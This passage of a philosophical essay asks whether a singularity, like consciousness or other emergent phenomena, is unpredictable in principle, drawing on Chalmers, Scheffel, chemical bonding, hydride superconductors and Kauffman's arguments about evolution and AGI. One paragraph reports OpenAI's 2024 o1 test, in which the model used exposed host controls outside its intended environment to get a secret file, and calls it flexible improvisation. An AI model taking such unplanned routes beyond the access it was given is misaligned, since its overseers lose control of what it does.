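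Other physicalists accept that we can coherently describe zombies but deny that zombies are possible. People who know no chemistry can coherently describe water that isn't H₂O, but no such water could exist, because water is H₂O. Similarly, pain might be a particular brain process even if nobody could work this out from a description of the process. Physicalists who argue this way can keep their physicalism, but they accept most of what Chalmers says about deduction. If they are right, Mary may be unable to work out what red looks like even though seeing red is nothing more than a physical event.

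Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, use biology to address the gap between brain and experience, tracing emergent features from life to nervous systems to the special neurobiological features of complex brains. Their account could help biologists decide which animals are conscious. It is less clear that it answers the original puzzle, since Mary could read it in her room and still wonder what red looks like.

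Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so we have to ask what would follow for a singularity on either side of it.

### A dilemma for the analogy

The argument runs as follows:

1. Either an ideal reasoner could deduce the facts about consciousness from the physical facts, or no reasoner could.
2. Suppose no reasoner could. Then, on the arguments above, the reason is that experience isn't a matter of function. We can specify everything a system does and still ask what it is like to be that system.
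3. A singularity is a matter of function. It happens if machines do certain things, such as designing better machines.
4. So the feature that would make consciousness unpredictable is missing from a singularity, and the analogy fails.
5. Suppose instead that an ideal reasoner could deduce the facts about consciousness. A singularity may then resemble consciousness closely, but the resemblance gives us no reason to think that either is unpredictable in principle.

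The zombie world illustrates step 4. It is physically identical to ours throughout its history, with the same computers and research papers. If our world has an intelligence explosion, the zombie world has one on the same day, so the zombies' lack of consciousness makes no difference to the date. Anyone here who forecasts the date correctly has a zombie twin who does so too.

The claim that nobody could have predicted consciousness conflates two predictions, one about what conscious creatures do and one about what it is like to be them. Speaking and writing are physical movements, so Chalmers's arguments allow that an ideal observer of the early Earth could have predicted that some animals would one day say "ouch" or even write books about the mystery of consciousness, but not that they would feel anything.

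The difficulty of explaining consciousness doesn't show that a singularity will be just as hard to predict in practice. Even if the facts about consciousness are deducible, nobody has deduced them after more than a century of brain science, but this is partly because nobody can measure another creature's experience from outside. Researchers can test how well a machine proves theorems or writes programs, though they would need experiments to find out whether they can extrapolate from the results.

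People who forecast a singularity are trying to predict Good's chain of machines designing better machines, which would run the same way whether or not any of the machines were conscious. We could also define a singularity to include consciousness, as Vinge's phrase about computers that "wake up" suggests. We might well be unable to deduce from physical facts that a singularity in this sense had arrived.

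To escape the dilemma, a defender of the analogy has to show that consciousness affects what machines can do, or that what a brain does is unpredictable in principle. People have argued for both claims.

### Does general intelligence require consciousness?

The physicist Robert Logan argues that it does in *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* (2017; also in the collection *AI and the Singularity*). He starts from the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, and access consciousness. A mental state is access-conscious if it is available "for use in reasoning and rationally guiding speech and action".

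Logan quickly dismisses phenomenal consciousness in computers because they have no nervous system and no integrated set of sense organs. He spends most of the essay on access consciousness, which he interprets as awareness of one's own thoughts. He says this awareness consists of listening to one's own silent speech. Silent speech requires the ability to speak to others, learning to speak requires wanting to communicate, and wanting to communicate requires emotions, which only living things have. Since computers aren't alive, he concludes that they can't be conscious, and that without consciousness they can't match human intelligence. He supports the last step with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's finding that emotion plays a part in human reasoning, decision-making and learning.

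Several links in this chain look weak. Logan wrote that he couldn't imagine how a computer could develop language. Language models have since learned to write fluent prose, and nobody gave them emotions or a body first. He could answer that they don't mean what they write, or that they learned from the words of people who had emotions. Either may be true, but a machine could design a better chip without meaning anything by it. Damasio's work shows how people reason, but something else might reason differently.

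Even if every step of the argument held, it wouldn't support the analogy, because Block defines access consciousness by its function. Your zombie twin has access consciousness, since the information in the twin's brain guides speech and action just as it does in yours. If a singularity requires access consciousness, it requires one more function, and the arguments about Mary and zombies give no reason to think that functions can't be deduced.

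Logan's position also fits poorly with the view that a singularity is unpredictable, because he makes a forecast from what computers are made of and what they lack. He calls the singularity "an impossible dream", though he softens this to a belief, recalling that people once claimed to have proved heavier-than-air flight impossible. His appeal to life is similar to other arguments that only organisms can be agents, which rest more on biology than on consciousness.

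Other sceptics about machine consciousness reject the link altogether. Big Questions Online's *Will Machines Ever Become Human?* (2012) predicts that digital computers will almost certainly become intelligent but will never be conscious, so people may one day face a world full of real zombies. On this view, machines without consciousness could still design better machines.

A defender could drop access consciousness and insist that human-level intelligence requires experience itself. Suppose it does, and that by a law of nature experience comes with a certain physical organisation. A forecaster could then ask when engineers will build something with that organisation, without needing to know what it feels like. Experience would hinder the forecast only if it affected matter in ways that physics doesn't cover.

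### Does consciousness change what matter does?

In what philosophers call downward causation, a whole affects its own parts in ways that the laws governing the parts don't account for. Chalmers distinguishes an emergent quality from emergent behaviour. Experience could be a new quality with no physical effects, as epiphenomenalism holds. With emergent behaviour, matter would move in unexpected ways whenever it formed certain complex arrangements, and physicists would need extra laws, which he calls configurational laws, to describe that motion.

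The argument about a singularity depends on emergent behaviour. Suppose an ideal reasoner knows the basic laws of physics and the state of every particle today. If there are also configurational laws that the reasoner doesn't know, it will get the future wrong, including the positions of the particles. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in this, but he knows of no compelling evidence for it.

He thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find it. On some interpretations, a quantum system evolves smoothly under the Schrödinger equation except during a measurement, when it jumps. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement. If a measurement requires some high-level arrangement of matter, then the rule about jumps is a configurational law. A few physicists have proposed that consciousness triggers the jump, which would make consciousness both a new quality and a cause. *From Maps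 to Metabolism* (2026) describes a related idea from the neuroscientist John Eccles. In his account, a non-physical mind selects among outcomes that quantum physics already allows, and it breaks no conservation law because it adds no energy to the brain.

*Consciousness can't be explained by brain chemistry alone, one philosopher argues*, an essay in Live Science, gives an evolutionary reason to believe that consciousness produces new forms of behaviour that physics alone could not. Natural selection favours creatures for what they do. If particles following ordinary laws already determine everything a creature does, its inner life makes no difference to its survival, and why inner life evolved is a mystery. It would be less of a mystery if consciousness did produce new behaviour.

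The essay fails as a defence of the analogy because it concedes that, for any useful behaviour that goes with consciousness, an unconscious mechanism could produce the same result. The version in Scientific American adds that progress in AI and robotics has made it clear that extremely complex behaviour can occur without any experience. If so, the research that drives an intelligence explosion could occur without it too.

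Critics doubt that downward causation exists. The cosmologist George Ellis, who defends it, has written that interacting electrons "allow and enable" thoughts to occur at the psychological level. The blog Why Evolution Is True, in *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will* (2020), replies that he might as well say that the electrons and other particles make the thoughts occur, which leaves no influence from the top. Some people who find the term useful mean much less by it. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, downward causation is strictly speaking neither downward nor causation. On that reading, every particle obeys the ordinary laws, and forecasters face no new obstacle.

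If experience does affect neurons, however, it would matter to a singularity mainly through people. Human researchers have to develop AI to the point where it can take over their work, and Laplace's demon couldn't deduce from physics alone when one of them would find the right algorithm. This is the strongest argument from downward causation against predicting a singularity, and it fits Chalmers's remark that other things might be strongly emergent because they depend on consciousness.

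But the same argument would imply that wheat harvests and elections are beyond forecasting, since they also depend on conscious people, and we do not usually conclude that. Insurers predict the number of car accidents in a large country quite closely by using records of what drivers have done, without deriving anything from the physics of drivers' brains. Those records include whatever influence consciousness has on driving. Forecasters of AI do the same when they work from the past output of researchers.

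### Scheffel's argument from information

Jan Scheffel, a plasma physicist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues instead in *On the Solvability of the Mind-Body Problem* that consciousness is unpredictable because the brain is too complex. His argument does not depend on what experience is like, so it would avoid the dilemma. If complexity alone makes the behaviour of a network of neurons unpredictable in principle, it could do the same for a network of chips.

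He begins with a principle from Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, that a theory must be simpler than the data it explains. A curve with ten adjustable numbers will pass through any ten data points, so it explains none of them. Scheffel then compares two rules that generate a series of numbers. In the linear rule

xₙ₊₁ = A + λxₙ

each number depends on the one before, but a short formula gives any term directly (for λ ≠ 1):

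xₖ = x₀λᵏ + A(1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ)

The logistic rule looks hardly more complicated:

xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ)

When λ is slightly below 4, the sequence looks random and has no comparable formula. We have to compute the first ninety-nine terms to find the hundredth.

Scheffel imagines robots on an island, each with twenty joints that move partly according to the logistic rule. Engineers try many starting values, fail to find any that make a robot jump without falling, and give up. When they return later, several robots are jumping over obstacles, and the engineers have no theory that explains how. Neurons also affect one another in nonlinear ways, and there are billions of them, so Scheffel concludes that a theory of consciousness is out of reach too.

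Scheffel's stronger claim is that consciousness is irreducible even in principle. Physicists have estimated that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. If we write out a term of the logistic series in terms of x₀, x₀ appears twice as many times with each step. After about 395 steps, the expression would need more than 10¹²⁰ bits. If a robot needs more steps than that to jump, Scheffel says, its jumping would "come as complete surprise to nature". He does a similar calculation for one neuron with 7,000 connections. If the neurons fire every 0.018 seconds, the expression for its state would need more bits than the universe can hold within the half second that a conscious sensation takes to form.

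The calculation measures the wrong thing because it counts the characters in a formula that nobody needs to write. Scheffel uses "reducible" to mean, among other things, explicitly solvable, but we can predict the 396th number without solving anything, by applying the rule 396 times. Each step multiplies a rounding error by less than four, which loses at most two binary digits of accuracy, so 396 steps lose at most 792. A computer that starts with the exact x₀ and carries a thousand binary digits will get the answer right to ten decimal places almost instantly.

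In Chaitin's own algorithmic information theory, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long the object is when written out. "Apply this rule 396 times to x₀" is a very short program, so the gigantic expression contains very little information beyond x₀ and λ.

Nor is the missing formula what makes the series erratic. When λ is exactly 4, one of the few exceptions Scheffel allows for, there is a formula:

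xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

The series is just as wild as it is for nearby values of λ.

Scheffel's example from nature is myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. It is a chain of 153 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, so there are 20¹⁵³, or about 10¹⁹⁹, possible chains. He treats this as a number of bits, finds it far above the limit, and concludes that myoglobin "could only evolve, it could not be designed". But 10¹⁹⁹ is the number of possibilities. To pick out one of them takes only

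log₂(20¹⁵³) = 153 × log₂ 20 ≈ 661 bits

which is less than the information in this paragraph. The argument would also rule out evolution. By Scheffel's own estimate no more than about 10¹²¹ changes of quantum state have occurred in the history of the visible universe, so natural selection can't have tried all the chains either. It found a good one without an exhaustive search, and a designer might do likewise.

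The robot example involves the same confusion. Scheffel says that engineers couldn't simulate the jumping because, with ten-digit accuracy, the twenty joints have 10²⁰⁰ possible starting states. That makes it hard to find a jumping robot by checking every state, but predicting what a particular robot will do requires only that robot's state and a record of what it meets on the island.

He answers part of this by arguing that a simulation that copies the robot step by step would be as complex as the robot, so it wouldn't be a theory and wouldn't give us understanding. That seems right, but a forecaster doesn't need understanding if the copy runs ahead of the original.

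Scheffel comes close to conceding the point in *Emergent Will* (2024), a later paper on free will. He argues that a conscious mind's future doesn't reduce to the states of its neurons. Yet he also imagines two identical, isolated conscious systems and says that we would certainly not expect their behaviour to diverge. If they don't diverge, anyone who starts one an hour before the other can predict the second by watching the first.

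The argument supports only the claim that some systems have no shortcut for predicting what they do, so we may have to run them to find out. This is weak emergence in Bedau's sense, and the facts can still be deduced. Scheffel says he has not tried to explain why the subjective as such is irreducible to the physical, so his argument doesn't support Chalmers's conclusion about experience either.

### Horgan and the neural code

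The science writer John Horgan makes a more modest argument from the brain against forecasters. In *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, published in Scientific American, he replies to the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who had written that reverse-engineering the brain was becoming more plausible. Sejnowski pointed to two simulations. One, by the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha, had about as many neurons as a cat's brain. The other, by Henry Markram in Lausanne, simplified its neurons less, and Markram had said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

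Horgan answered that neither program could do even the simplest things a waking brain does. He compared them to the model planes that islanders in Melanesia built from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right shape but couldn't fly.

Horgan mainly criticized an estimate of the brain's computing speed. A brain has about 100 billion cells, each with up to 100,000 connections. If every connection handles one signal a second, and if only those signals matter, the brain performs at least a quadrillion operations a second. Computers were approaching that speed, and enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil inferred that they would soon match and then surpass the brain's abilities. Horgan objected to the assumption that only those signals matter, because the brain may also process information inside single cells and across large groups of them. Nobody knows the neural code, the scheme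 by which electrical pulses carry information, and there may be several codes that change with experience. So scientists don't know what a simulation of the brain must include.

He wrote that the prophecies of artificial brains may come true some day, "but there is no reason to believe them now". His objection would no longer hold if someone cracked the neural code.

This is a sound objection to forecasts that treat the brain's speed as the level machines must reach, since an error about what counts as an operation could greatly change the estimate of that speed. It has much less force against forecasts based on what machines can already do, because engineers built language models without copying the brain's code or needing to know it.

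### What a forecast of abilities would leave open

If consciousness is strongly emergent, nobody could deduce from a singularity's inputs whether the machines would be conscious. Even a forecaster who correctly predicted all their abilities, including the year they overtake human engineers and how fast they improve afterwards, couldn't tell from this whether they had experiences. She would also need the laws that connect physical systems with experience, and the only experience we know directly is our own.

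*From Maps to Metabolism* argues that consciousness depends on physical processes with the right organisation, perhaps including the self-maintaining chemistry of metabolism, and that running the right computation isn't enough. A machine could have this organisation, but only if engineers built it in. If this is correct, two data centres could run the same programs and make the same discoveries in the same year, and only one of them might contain any experience. A forecast of their discoveries based on computing power and algorithms would be equally accurate for both.

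Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify objections to machine consciousness partly by how much they exclude. Some objections challenge only computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and leave it possible that digital systems will be conscious. Others raise practical obstacles to digital consciousness. So rejecting computational functionalism, as *From Maps to Metabolism* does, does not settle whether the machines of a singularity would be conscious.

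Waiting might not settle whether a machine is conscious. Broad's archangel could learn how ammonia smells by smelling some, but nobody can directly observe a machine's experience. Scheffel is more persuasive here than on complexity. He points out that an advanced program with no inner life could give any response that a conscious one would, so tests of behaviour such as Turing's, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent, can measure intelligence but can't reliably detect consciousness. People living after a singularity could know when machines overtook them and still disagree about whether the machines felt anything.

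## Precedents in chemistry and biology

Chemistry and biology offer the closest thing we have to tests of the claim that a property is unpredictable if it arises from simpler parts. Broad wrote in 1925 that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. But Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of electrons in 1926, and a year later two physicists used it to explain why atoms bond. Biologists have argued for longer, and with less agreement, about whether anyone could have predicted what evolution would produce.

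### The chemical bond

In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London considered two hydrogen atoms, a and b, with one electron each. We might expect electron 1 to stay with a and electron 2 with b. But electrons are identical, so the reverse arrangement is just as good, and the state of the pair has to combine the two:

ψ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

Heitler and London calculated the energy of this state for different distances between the atoms. The energy falls as the atoms approach, reaches a minimum, and rises if they come any closer. The atoms settle at the distance where the energy is lowest, forming a chemical bond. This method makes the bond only about two-thirds as strong as the real one, but later calculations corrected the error. In the 1960s the theorists Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a bond strength that differed slightly from the best measurement, which was Gerhard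 Herzberg's. Herzberg measured again and got a value close to theirs.

Broad said that chemistry lacked a law of composition, a rule for working out how a whole behaves from how its parts behave elsewhere. Schrödinger's equation is such a rule, because it applies both to one electron near one nucleus and to many electrons near many nuclei. Chemists can now use it to calculate the spacing of atoms in a silver chloride crystal to within a few per cent, without measuring one.

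Brian McLaughlin argued in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) that this science, rather than philosophical criticism, ended the movement. He thought the emergentists' doctrine was coherent. It implied that atoms in certain arrangements exert forces that smaller groups of particles never exert, but physicists then explained bonding without any such forces. On his account, the emergentists had a reasonable scientific hypothesis that turned out to be false. Someone who now says that a singularity is unpredictable in principle is also making a scientific claim that could turn out to be false, and calling the singularity emergent doesn't make that claim more likely to be true.

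The new physics never threatened Samuel Alexander's version of the doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that a calculator of unlimited ability, given the state of the universe before life began, might predict where all matter would later be. He denied only that it could predict the new qualities of living and thinking things. Forecasters of a singularity could accept that limit, because chips, power stations and printed research papers are all matter whose location such a calculator might predict.

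Chemistry's success is also less complete than it sounds. The philosopher Robin Hendry objects that chemists usually put the positions of the nuclei into the calculation by hand, so they assume a molecule's shape instead of deriving it. And Heitler and London knew before they started that hydrogen atoms pair up. Calculating a property before anyone had observed it would be a harder test.

### A superconductor predicted in advance

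A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a certain temperature. In 2014 theorists calculated that hydrogen sulphide, a gas in ordinary conditions, would become a metal under enough pressure and superconduct up to about 80 K (−193 °C) at 160 gigapascals, roughly 1.6 million times atmospheric pressure. According to *Conventional superconductivity at 190 K at high pressures* (2014), no experiments on the substance above 100 gigapascals were known, so the theorists had no measurements at such pressures to work from.

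Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz tested hydrogen sulphide. *Superconducting hydrides under pressure* (2019) recounts that the compound was easy to obtain and that the theorists had a good record, since they had correctly predicted that sodium becomes transparent when compressed. The group first found superconductivity at 50 to 60 K, in reasonable agreement with the calculation. But samples that had been above 220 K while under pressure later superconducted at about 190 K. The group's 2015 paper, *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures*, raised the figure to 203 K (−70 °C), then a record.

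The theorists correctly predicted that hydrogen sulphide would superconduct, but their predicted temperature was more than 120 degrees too low, probably because hydrogen sulphide breaks down under pressure and leaves a compound richer in hydrogen. At almost the same time, another team had calculated the properties of (H₂S)₂H₂, which has three hydrogen atoms for every sulphur atom, and predicted 191 to 204 K at 200 gigapascals. Both teams had good equations, but the first was wrong about which substance would form in the pressure cell.

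A few physicists dispute the result. *Absence of magnetic evidence for superconductivity in hydrides under high pressure* (2021) challenges the magnetic measurements, which *Superconducting hydrides under pressure* treats as the final convincing evidence. That review also cites the loss of all electrical resistance and a shift in the critical temperature when the experimenters replaced hydrogen with deuterium, its heavier isotope. If the majority is right, chemists did what Broad said they couldn't do for compounds.

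But they needed a theory of superconductivity first. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the phenomenon by accident in 1911 while cooling mercury, and physicists took until 1957 to explain it. This fits Broad's view that we have to wait for the first instance of a new kind of behaviour, even if we can predict later ones. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity in copper oxides at temperatures that hardly anyone had thought possible, and physicists still don't agree on how these materials work.

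### The swim bladder

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators have made the best-developed case for unpredictability in biology. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that physicists can make predictions only if they know which quantities matter, such as a planet's position and momentum, and what values these can take. The set of all possible combinations of values is called a phase space, and the laws of motion determine a system's path through it. Physicists can define this space even when they don't know how many particles there are, because one more electron would be just like the others. But Longo and colleagues argue that evolution keeps adding new kinds of quantities, so nobody can write down its phase space in advance.

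Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets many fish hover in the water without effort. Biologists believe it evolved from a lung. Darwin thought the lung had evolved from the swim bladder, so the order isn't obvious even in hindsight. In Longo and colleagues' account, water got into the lungs of some fish. The ratio of air to water in the sac then affected whether the fish sank or floated, which gave the sac a possible use besides breathing. Where this helped, natural selection gradually turned the sac into an organ for controlling buoyancy. Biologists call such a change of use an exaptation.

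The swim bladder then made a new way of life possible, since a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside swim bladders. Selection had favoured the organ because it kept fish afloat, not because it could house worms.

Longo and colleagues say nobody could list all the exaptations open to human beings over the next three million years, because nobody can name every environment in which our descendants might live, or tell when a list of those environments is complete. Kauffman had already argued in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) that we can't assign probabilities to exaptations. To do so, we would need to know the set of possible outcomes, as we know that a die has six faces. If the same held for AI, even probabilistic forecasts would be impossible.

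The argument is strong as far as the complete list goes. But from "nobody can list every use of a lung" it doesn't follow that nobody could have foreseen this one. Suppose an engineer who has never heard of swim bladders wants to keep a fish from sinking. If its flesh has volume V and is 5 per cent denser than water, she needs to add a volume G of gas such that

1.05V = V + G

so G is 5 per cent of V. A sac of gas is the obvious place to put it, and a lung is a sac of gas. She might not know which fish would evolve one, or when. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates evolved strikingly similar eyes independently, which suggests that some solutions are likely to turn up wherever the problem does. Existing anatomy also narrows the options. *A Quantum Model of Exaptation* (2013) quotes the biologists Gerhart and Kirschner, who hold that an animal's present body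 determines the kind and amount of variation it can produce.

Kauffman's conclusion about probability is also too strong. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published a method for estimating the chance of meeting something new without any list of what it might be. He credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Suppose we net N insects and n₁ of the species appear in the net exactly once. Then

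P(next insect belongs to a new species) ≈ n₁/N

If 30 species appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 insects, the chance that the next insect belongs to an unseen species is about 3 per cent. The method assumes that we keep drawing from the same population, and Kauffman would say that evolution doesn't stay the same for long enough. That is a fair reason to distrust such estimates over three million years, but a much weaker one over three years.

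### When, but not what

Kauffman himself thinks some emergent events are predictable. Kauffman and Roli (2024) argue in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* that we should expect life to arise in the universe, although we cannot deduce what it will evolve into.

Their reasoning begins with a theorem from 1959 about points and lines. If you scatter many points on a page and join random pairs with lines, only small clusters form at first. When the number of lines passes half the number of points, one giant cluster suddenly appears. You can predict when this will happen, but not which points the cluster will include.

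Chemistry may have a similar threshold. As molecules grow longer, the number of ways to make each one increases. A chain of ten units can form from two shorter chains in nine ways. The number of possible reactions, R, therefore grows faster than the number of kinds of molecule. Suppose each kind has a small fixed chance p of speeding up any given reaction. It will then speed up pR reactions on average. When pR reaches between one and two, sets of molecules appear whose members help to produce one another. If p is one in a million, that happens at between one and two million possible reactions. Kauffman and Roli regard such self-reproducing sets as the likely beginning of life.

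The model is crude, and no experiment has confirmed that life began this way. Researchers have used computers to identify such sets in the metabolism of 6,700 kinds of bacteria and other simple cells, but they have not yet shown that the sets reproduce in a test tube. Kauffman and Roli also claim, much less plausibly, that we can't use any mathematics based on set theory to deduce the future of evolution, because we can't list the uses of things. But population geneticists routinely use ordinary equations to predict how fast a useful gene will spread.

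Still, Kauffman treats the arrival of life as predictable and its later inventions as unpredictable, which complicates citing him against forecasting a singularity. The arrival of a singularity could also be predictable even if what follows is not.

He has even applied the idea to technology. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, with Kauffman as a co-author, assume that people invent things by modifying a good or combining up to four of them, and that a small fixed fraction of the attempts succeed. If M is the number of kinds of goods, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, then

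Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ = P[α₁C(Mₜ, 1) + α₂C(Mₜ, 2) + α₃C(Mₜ, 3) + α₄C(Mₜ, 4)]

where P and the α's set the chance of success. Ten goods make 45 pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. So M hardly changes for a very long time and then shoots up. Koppl and colleagues conclude that a sudden takeoff like the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen eventually, with no special cause. The equation doesn't mention steam engines or any other particular invention, because it needs only the number of goods.

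An open-ended list of uses is therefore no obstacle to forecasting how fast new uses will appear. Whether this particular forecast is any good is another matter. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a version for continuous time that allows combinations of any size, and in which the number of things becomes infinite at a definite date:

t\* = t₀ + 1/(να · ln 2 · 2^M₀)

Here M₀ is the number of things at the starting time t₀, and να is the rate at which combinations succeed. Adding a single thing to M₀ halves the time left, so using the formula requires an exact count of everything in existence. Koppl and colleagues had a related problem when they adjusted their model to fit the growth of world output since AD 1, because it fitted reasonably well whether they started with 50 kinds of goods or 88. They mention evidence that a singularity may come around 2050, but warn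 against "Chicken Littleism".

### From lungs to algorithms

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument about evolution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system with the full range of abilities that natural intelligence has. They rely on the idea of an affordance, which is a use or an obstacle that something presents to a particular organism. A step affords climbing, for instance. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on its corners. Their argument has four steps:

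1. A general intelligence must be able to discover new uses for things, as people do when they plug a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories its designers gave it, whether they did so explicitly or through the way they trained it.
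4. So an algorithm cannot discover new uses, and AGI is impossible for machines that run algorithms.

They illustrate this with a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving around at random, the robot may find out that the block is hard and sharp. But it would still need a way to tell that these properties matter for the task and that being able to push the block to the left does not. If the task takes several steps, the robot may get no sign that it is getting closer. If programmers supply the missing rule, the robot hasn't discovered anything.

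The conclusion is itself a prediction about AI, and Roli and colleagues base it on how the machines work. If they are right, we can forecast that no singularity will come from machines of the present type, however much computing power we add. They also believe that the future is open and will surprise us, so they anticipate a charge of inconsistency. They reply that they rule out AGI only within the current algorithmic framework, and that something else, perhaps robots made from living cells, might succeed. This reply is reasonable, but it means that their paper can't support the view that knowing a singularity's inputs is no help in predicting whether it will happen.

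The argument is weak where it infers that machines can't find new uses for an object because the uses can't all be listed. People can't list all the uses of an engine block either, and they still find new ones. A short program can print every possible English sentence in order of length, including "Crack the coconut on the engine block." The difficulty is selecting the useful ones. To show that machines can't find new uses, the argument would have to explain why they must fail at this selection. The robot example shows only that a machine that searches blindly would be slow.

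Some algorithms have found uses for things that nobody had told them about. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits by making random changes, testing them on real hardware and keeping what worked. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but one of the circuits turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, although neither the program nor its instructions contained any concept of one.

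Agents built on language models do this more flexibly. When OpenAI tested its model o1 in 2024, one task was to break into a program running on another computer and read a secret file, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found the host system's controls exposed, and used them to start a fresh copy of the program with a command that printed the file. The testers hadn't planned this route. Even if it was implicit in what the model had learned from text about computers, a plumber's improvisation with duct tape may likewise be implicit in what the plumber has learned.

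Roli and colleagues' reply to such cases is that a system that is given its goals has none of its own. Engineers decided that the circuit should oscillate and that the model should read the file. Organisms, they argue, have goals because they must keep working to stay alive, while nothing matters to an algorithm. This may well be true, but it changes the claim from machines being unable to find new means to machines being unable to choose their own ends. An intelligence explosion mainly requires the ability to find new means, and people could supply the goal of designing a better machine. If nobody supplied that goal, the machines might not be inclined to continue, and Chalmers lists such disinclination among the things that could prevent an explosion.

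They also say that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that its actions don't grow out of its own history as an organism's do. This description fits a pocket calculator better than a language model, whose answers depend on billions of numbers set during its training. Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin complained in 2021 that biologists who contrast organisms with machines are often thinking of twentieth-century machines.

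Johannes Jaeger, one of the three, later made the argument more explicit in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), which proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He thinks present systems' architecture is too flat for agency, however large the models become, because it lacks the circular organisation by which a living thing produces its own parts.

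In a July 2026 interview, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger put more weight on judgment. A bacterium can tell sugar from poison because its survival depends on the difference, but a computer has nothing at stake, so people have to tell it what is good or bad. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as chess, where every legal move is well defined, and large worlds, where one must first work out what the problem is. In his view, algorithms work only in small worlds. Asked why he was so sure, he said that his argument is logical, not empirical, and that judgment is "not in their design capacity". He allowed that people might one day build a different sort of device that has judgment, though he thought nobody was seriously trying.

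He also said that AI models were reaching a plateau, which benchmark results from 2026 do not support, but his main argument doesn't depend on that. Most usefully, he conceded that if intelligence is only problem-solving, current AI shows plenty of it. People still disagree about how much of AI research is solving problems already posed and how much is choosing which problems are worth posing. If machines could only solve problems posed by people, human judgment would limit how fast they could improve one another, and an intelligence explosion would be slower or might not happen. We can find out by watching what happens when researchers hand over more of their work to AI. An argument from design can't settle the question because it doesn't measure how much judgment the work requires.

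### Human intelligence as a precedent

Human intelligence emerged from a measurable ingredient, brain tissue. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving a brain into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in a few drops. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the brains of four men contained an average of 86 billion neurons. She had found that in other primates the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to the brain's mass. By that rule, a primate brain as large as ours should have about 93 billion, so the human brain has roughly the number of neurons that would be expected for its size. A rodent brain of the same size would have only about 12 billion.

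People did extraordinary things with these brains, as the record summarised by Koppl and colleagues shows. Anatomically modern humans appeared perhaps 200,000 years ago. Before the Industrial Revolution, average output per person stayed between about 450 and 700 dollars a year, at 1990 prices. It reached about 870 dollars by 1870 and over 7,600 by 2008.

Neuron counts offer some support for the view that a singularity would be emergent. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but humans have achieved far more than three times as much. An observer who knew only the neuron counts of animals 200,000 years ago might have guessed that one of the apes would be unusually good at learning, but she could hardly have foreseen writing or steam engines. She might also have picked the wrong animal, because an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, more than a human.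 Most of these are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, so counting only the cortex would have corrected the mistake. But in 2014 another team, using a different method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has almost twice as many neurons in its neocortex as we do.

Brains of modern size existed for most of 200,000 years before output per person took off, so their size cannot explain when it did. This is evidence against a simple account in which intelligence appears once a brain is big enough. Something else must have been growing in the meantime, and Koppl and colleagues think it was the stock of tools and techniques, along with the trade that spread them. They cite stone that people carried beyond the likely limits of their own territories as early as 130,000 years ago. An observer who tracked tools, trade and population as well as neurons would have had much better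 evidence that something was building up, though probably still not enough to predict when the Industrial Revolution would happen.

Forecasters who look only at computing power are like someone trying to predict human history by counting neurons. Comparing computers with brains, as Horgan's opponents did, doesn't solve this problem, because the human brain reached its full size long before most of the developments we would want to predict. Forecasters can do better by also observing what machines do and how quickly people and machines build on one another's results.

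### How people choose the cases

Each of these precedents is famous because of how it turned out. Hydrogen sulphide is well known because the prediction led to a record superconducting temperature. Silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, is a less popular example. In 2006 theorists estimated that it would superconduct at 166 K under 202 gigapascals, but two years later Eremets's group reported 17 K at roughly half that pressure. Similarly, Kauffman chose the swim bladder because it is surprising. Animals that evolved thicker fur when the climate turned cold get little attention because that change was easy to predict.

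To learn how often people can predict emergent properties, we would have to choose the cases before knowing the results. For example, we could take every superconductor that theorists proposed in a given decade and check what experimenters found. The rise of human intelligence can't be part of such a sample, because only an intelligent species could ask about it. However unlikely the event was, anyone asking would find that it had happened.

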